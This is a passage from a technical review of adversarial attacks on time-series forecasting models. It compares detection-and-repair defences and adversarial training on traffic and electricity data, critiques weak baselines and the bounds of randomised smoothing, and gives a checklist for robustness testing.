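Anand and Pappas also found that extending the history from 128 to 512 readings improved clean accuracy but raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold, so a test with a short history can understate the risk for a model that will run with a long one. In a simplified linear version of their forecaster, the error under attack likewise grew with both the history and the horizon. The forecast was usually most sensitive to the latest readings, so a test that attacks only older readings would also understate the damage.

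Zhang and colleagues tested no defence. Tang and colleagues later hardened pretrained forecasters with adversarial fine-tuning, but they scored the results on undisturbed histories. They used this method partly because fine-tuning itself can overfit and leave a model oversensitive to slight changes in its input. A robustness test of a pretrained model therefore stops being valid once someone fine-tunes the model, even on clean data.

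### Detection and repair

Another approach leaves the forecaster unchanged and checks its input. A detector flags suspicious histories, and a second component repairs them. This is attractive for large pretrained models. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), which proposes a detector for such models, argues that adversarial training is impractical when a model is expensive to retrain and that it often reduces accuracy on clean data. It also warns that many detectors train on examples of attacks and can miss other kinds. Its own detector compares forecasts made from shortened versions of the same history, on the idea that tampering makes the forecasts disagree.

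In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023) tried detection and repair on hourly call volumes at 100 mobile base stations in Milan. The forecaster reads the values from one, two and 24 hours earlier. They compared an undefended forecaster, an adversarially trained one, and two systems with a detector. The first passes flagged histories through a denoising network and then to the undefended forecaster. The second sends them to the adversarially trained forecaster instead. The table gives the MSE when the attack alters all three values by up to 30% of the data's range.

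| System | No windows attacked | 20% attacked | 50% attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.017 | 0.037 | 0.066 | 0.115 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| Detector and denoiser | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.076 |
| Detector and second forecaster | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.089 |

Ilbert and colleagues computed every disturbance against the undefended forecaster, then fed the same altered histories to all four systems. They describe their attacker as fully informed, but it never uses the detector, the denoiser or the weights of the adversarially trained forecaster. An informed attacker would look for a history that passes the detector and still misleads the forecaster, or one that the denoiser makes worse. The figures for the three defended systems are therefore lower limits on the damage such an attacker could do, and the detector and denoiser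 may be a worse compromise than they appear.

The detector was also weak, flagging 39% of clean windows and only 57% of the windows in the last column. An attack that moves all three readings together resembles an ordinary change in traffic, as Ilbert and colleagues also note.

In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate system for forecasting electricity demand. Six small models each score one kind of evidence, such as the time of day or the consistency of the forecast, and a seventh decides whether to reject the history. If the history is rejected, the system finds a similar clean window from the same customer and shrinks the history's fast fluctuations by an amount calibrated on that window. If no clean window is close enough, the system skips the repair and forecasts by repeating recent values. Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds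 on average.

The best version of the detector had an F1 score above 0.91 on all three datasets. This score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. However, the detector was trained and tested on the same two kinds of attack, one that queries the forecaster and one that generates realistic anomalies. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, but neither attack uses that knowledge.

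The repair step made the forecast more than 1% worse for 2.1% of repaired histories. That share rose to 8.4% when the histories came from a different season than the reference windows, and to 9.7% for rare events. The system also did not repair 45% of the rare-event histories it had rejected, so those got the simple repeated forecast just when demand was unusual. Because the repair shrinks fast fluctuations, it would leave most of a slow drift or constant shift in place, and so would do little against an attacker who changes the level of the series.

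### Gains measured against a collapsed baseline

Ilbert and colleagues report that their best system's MSE on clean data was 2.71 times lower than that of adversarial training. The undefended forecaster's MSE was 2.94 times lower. The adversarially trained model's clean MSE of 0.051 was about three quarters of the variance of the series, which means that the model barely used its input. Adversarial training had failed in this experiment, so almost any forecaster would have beaten it.

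The adversarially trained network probably performed poorly for two reasons. The perturbation budget in training was 30% of the data's range, or about 1.15 standard deviations, and the one-weight forecaster ignores its input at budgets above 1.13. The team also updated the weights only once per pass through the data, so the network received only 15 updates. A smaller budget and more frequent updates might have produced a much stronger competitor.

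Shi and colleagues report a more extreme case. They measured how far a forecast moved from the one made on the clean history, using relative squared error. A flat line at the mean of the clean forecast scores exactly 1. The table gives four of their twelve combinations of data, attack and forecaster. TimeLLM is a language model adapted to forecasting.

| Data and attack | Forecaster | Before repair | After repair | Reduction |
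|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regions, query attack | TimeLLM | 0.83 | 0.42 | 50% |
| US regions, generated anomalies | TimeLLM | 10.4 | 1.14 | 89% |
| Single customers, query attack | TimesFM | 3,627 | 2,004 | 45% |
| Single customers, generated anomalies | TimesFM | 452,258 | 408,390 | 10% |

The 50% reduction in the first row produces a usable forecast. The 89% reduction in the second still leaves the forecast slightly worse than a flat line, and the 45% reduction in the third leaves it about 2,000 times worse. In five of the twelve combinations, the score stayed above 1 after repair. The largest scores probably come from customers with nearly constant consumption, where the scale's denominator is close to zero. If so, a handful of windows largely determine the average.

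The comparison for the detector has a similar flaw. Half the test windows were clean, so a detector that rejects every window gets an F1 score of 0.67. The baseline, a commercial detector from the forecasting service TimeGPT, never exceeded 0.32.

A baseline can also look weak because the comparison uses only one of its settings. Liu and colleagues chose smoothing noise of 0.1 for their main comparison, after validation tests in which no noise level was best at every attack size. In a side test on Electricity with nine series altered, raising the noise to 0.3 cut the loss from 0.83 to 0.73, slightly below the mini-max model's 0.75. Without an attack, the larger noise raised the loss from 0.22 to 0.31, so the better defence depends on how often attacks occur.

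### Attacks of a kind the defence has not met

Every defence trains the model against particular disturbances, and the model may learn to resist only those. The traffic forecasters trained on false congestion, for instance, lost much of their protection when the attack spread two links further along the road.

Most tests ignore the timing of an attack. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) attacks a forecaster of household electricity use as the data arrive, and chooses which time steps to disturb. It disturbs fewer than 10% of them and raised the RMSE on those steps by a factor of up to 2.42. If the clean error were the same at every step, the RMSE over all steps would rise by only about 22%, so a test that reports one average would make the attack look minor.

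The factor of 2.42 may be too high. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say they attack when the forecaster is most confident, but their rule triggers an attack when the prediction interval is unusually wide, which normally means low confidence. The forecast may therefore have already been poor at the attacked steps, so a fair comparison needs the clean error on those same steps.

### A checklist for the test

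The order matters because the early steps are cheap and can show that the later results would be worthless.

1. Define the attacker before training: which readings the attacker can change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Give each stored reading a single false value across all the windows that contain it, as Su and colleagues require.
2. Run the search on a linear forecaster, where the answer is known. With a one-step horizon and a limit of $\varepsilon$ per reading, the worst movement is $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. With several steps and a limit on the Euclidean size of the disturbance, it is that limit times the largest singular value of the weight matrix. If the search falls short of these values, fix it before going on.
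3. Attack the complete system with the history length and horizon that it will have in service, including any normalisation, smoothing, detector and repair step.
4. Increase the number of search steps and try several step sizes and random starts until the error stops rising.
5. Vary the budget from zero to well past the one used in training, until the forecast is no better than a naive one. Wherever the error falls as the budget grows, replace it with the highest value found so far.
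6. Add a query attack, an attack computed on the undefended model, and a simple rescaling of the history. For each window, keep whichever result is worst.
7. Add at least one kind of attack that played no part in training or in choosing the settings.
8. Report the clean error and the error under attack for the hardened model, the same network without a defence, and a naive forecaster. Tune rival defences with the same effort.
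9. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and report the errors on the attacked series and hours separately from the overall average.

If a gradient attack does less harm than a query attack in step 6, something is blocking the gradient, and the results from steps 4 and 5 overstate the forecaster's robustness.

### What smoothing can guarantee

A mathematical guarantee avoids all these problems because it covers every attack within its limits, including those that nobody has thought of. Liu and colleagues prove one for randomised smoothing with several series. Let $G(r)$ be the probability that the smoothed forecast of every series falls at or below chosen values $r$, and let $G_\delta(r)$ be the same probability after a disturbance $\delta$. With $d$ series and smoothing noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,

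$$\sup_r\,\big|G(r)-G_\delta(r)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\,\lVert\delta\rVert ,$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of all squared changes to the history. The corresponding result from Yoon and colleagues covers one series and holds only for vanishingly small disturbances.

The proof moves the disturbance from the history to the noise. Forecasting from $x+\delta$ with noise centred on zero is the same as forecasting from $x$ with noise centred on $\delta$. As the centre moves from zero to $\delta$, the probability changes at a rate of at most $\mathbb{E}|\delta\cdot\epsilon|/\sigma$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, because a probability is never larger than 1. This bound does not depend on the network's weights, so the result holds for any forecaster.

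Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once its right-hand side reaches 1. With ten series and noise of 0.1, this happens when the disturbance over the whole history has a Euclidean norm of $0.1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.03. Spread evenly over ten series of 96 readings, that is a change of about 0.001 per reading.

Much of this weakness comes from the last step of the proof. The quantity $\delta\cdot\epsilon$ is a single normal variable with an average absolute value of about $0.80\lVert\delta\rVert$, which Liu and colleagues replace with the much larger $\sqrt d\,\lVert\delta\rVert$. Without that replacement, the bound would be informative up to a disturbance of 0.125. The best possible bound that ignores the forecaster's weights is $2\Phi(\lVert\delta\rVert/2\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The table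 compares this bound with the published one for ten series and noise of 0.1.

| Total disturbance | Published bound | Best possible bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | no information | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | no information | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | no information | 0.99 |

Even the best bound covers only small disturbances. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the attacker could change each reading by up to half the largest value in the history. If that value is 1, changing all 96 readings of one series by the full amount gives a disturbance with a Euclidean norm of 4.9, almost ten times the size in the last row of the table.

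More noise extends the guarantee to larger attacks but reduces accuracy. Suppose an attacker can change each of 96 readings by 0.1, a Euclidean distance of 0.98. To keep every forecast probability from moving by more than 0.5, the best bound requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.73 on each reading, about seven times the attacker's change to that reading.

The guarantee also limits how much of the forecast distribution can move, but not how far. A bound of 0.12 lets 12% of it move any distance, so the bound does not limit the squared error. In practice, the operator also estimates the distribution from a finite sample. With 100 sampled forecasts, an estimated probability near one half has a standard error of 0.05.

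Finally, the theorem assumes noise of a fixed size, but Liu and colleagues tested smoothing with noise proportional to each reading. An attacker who changes a reading then also changes the amount of noise added to it, which the proof does not allow for. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover their test results.
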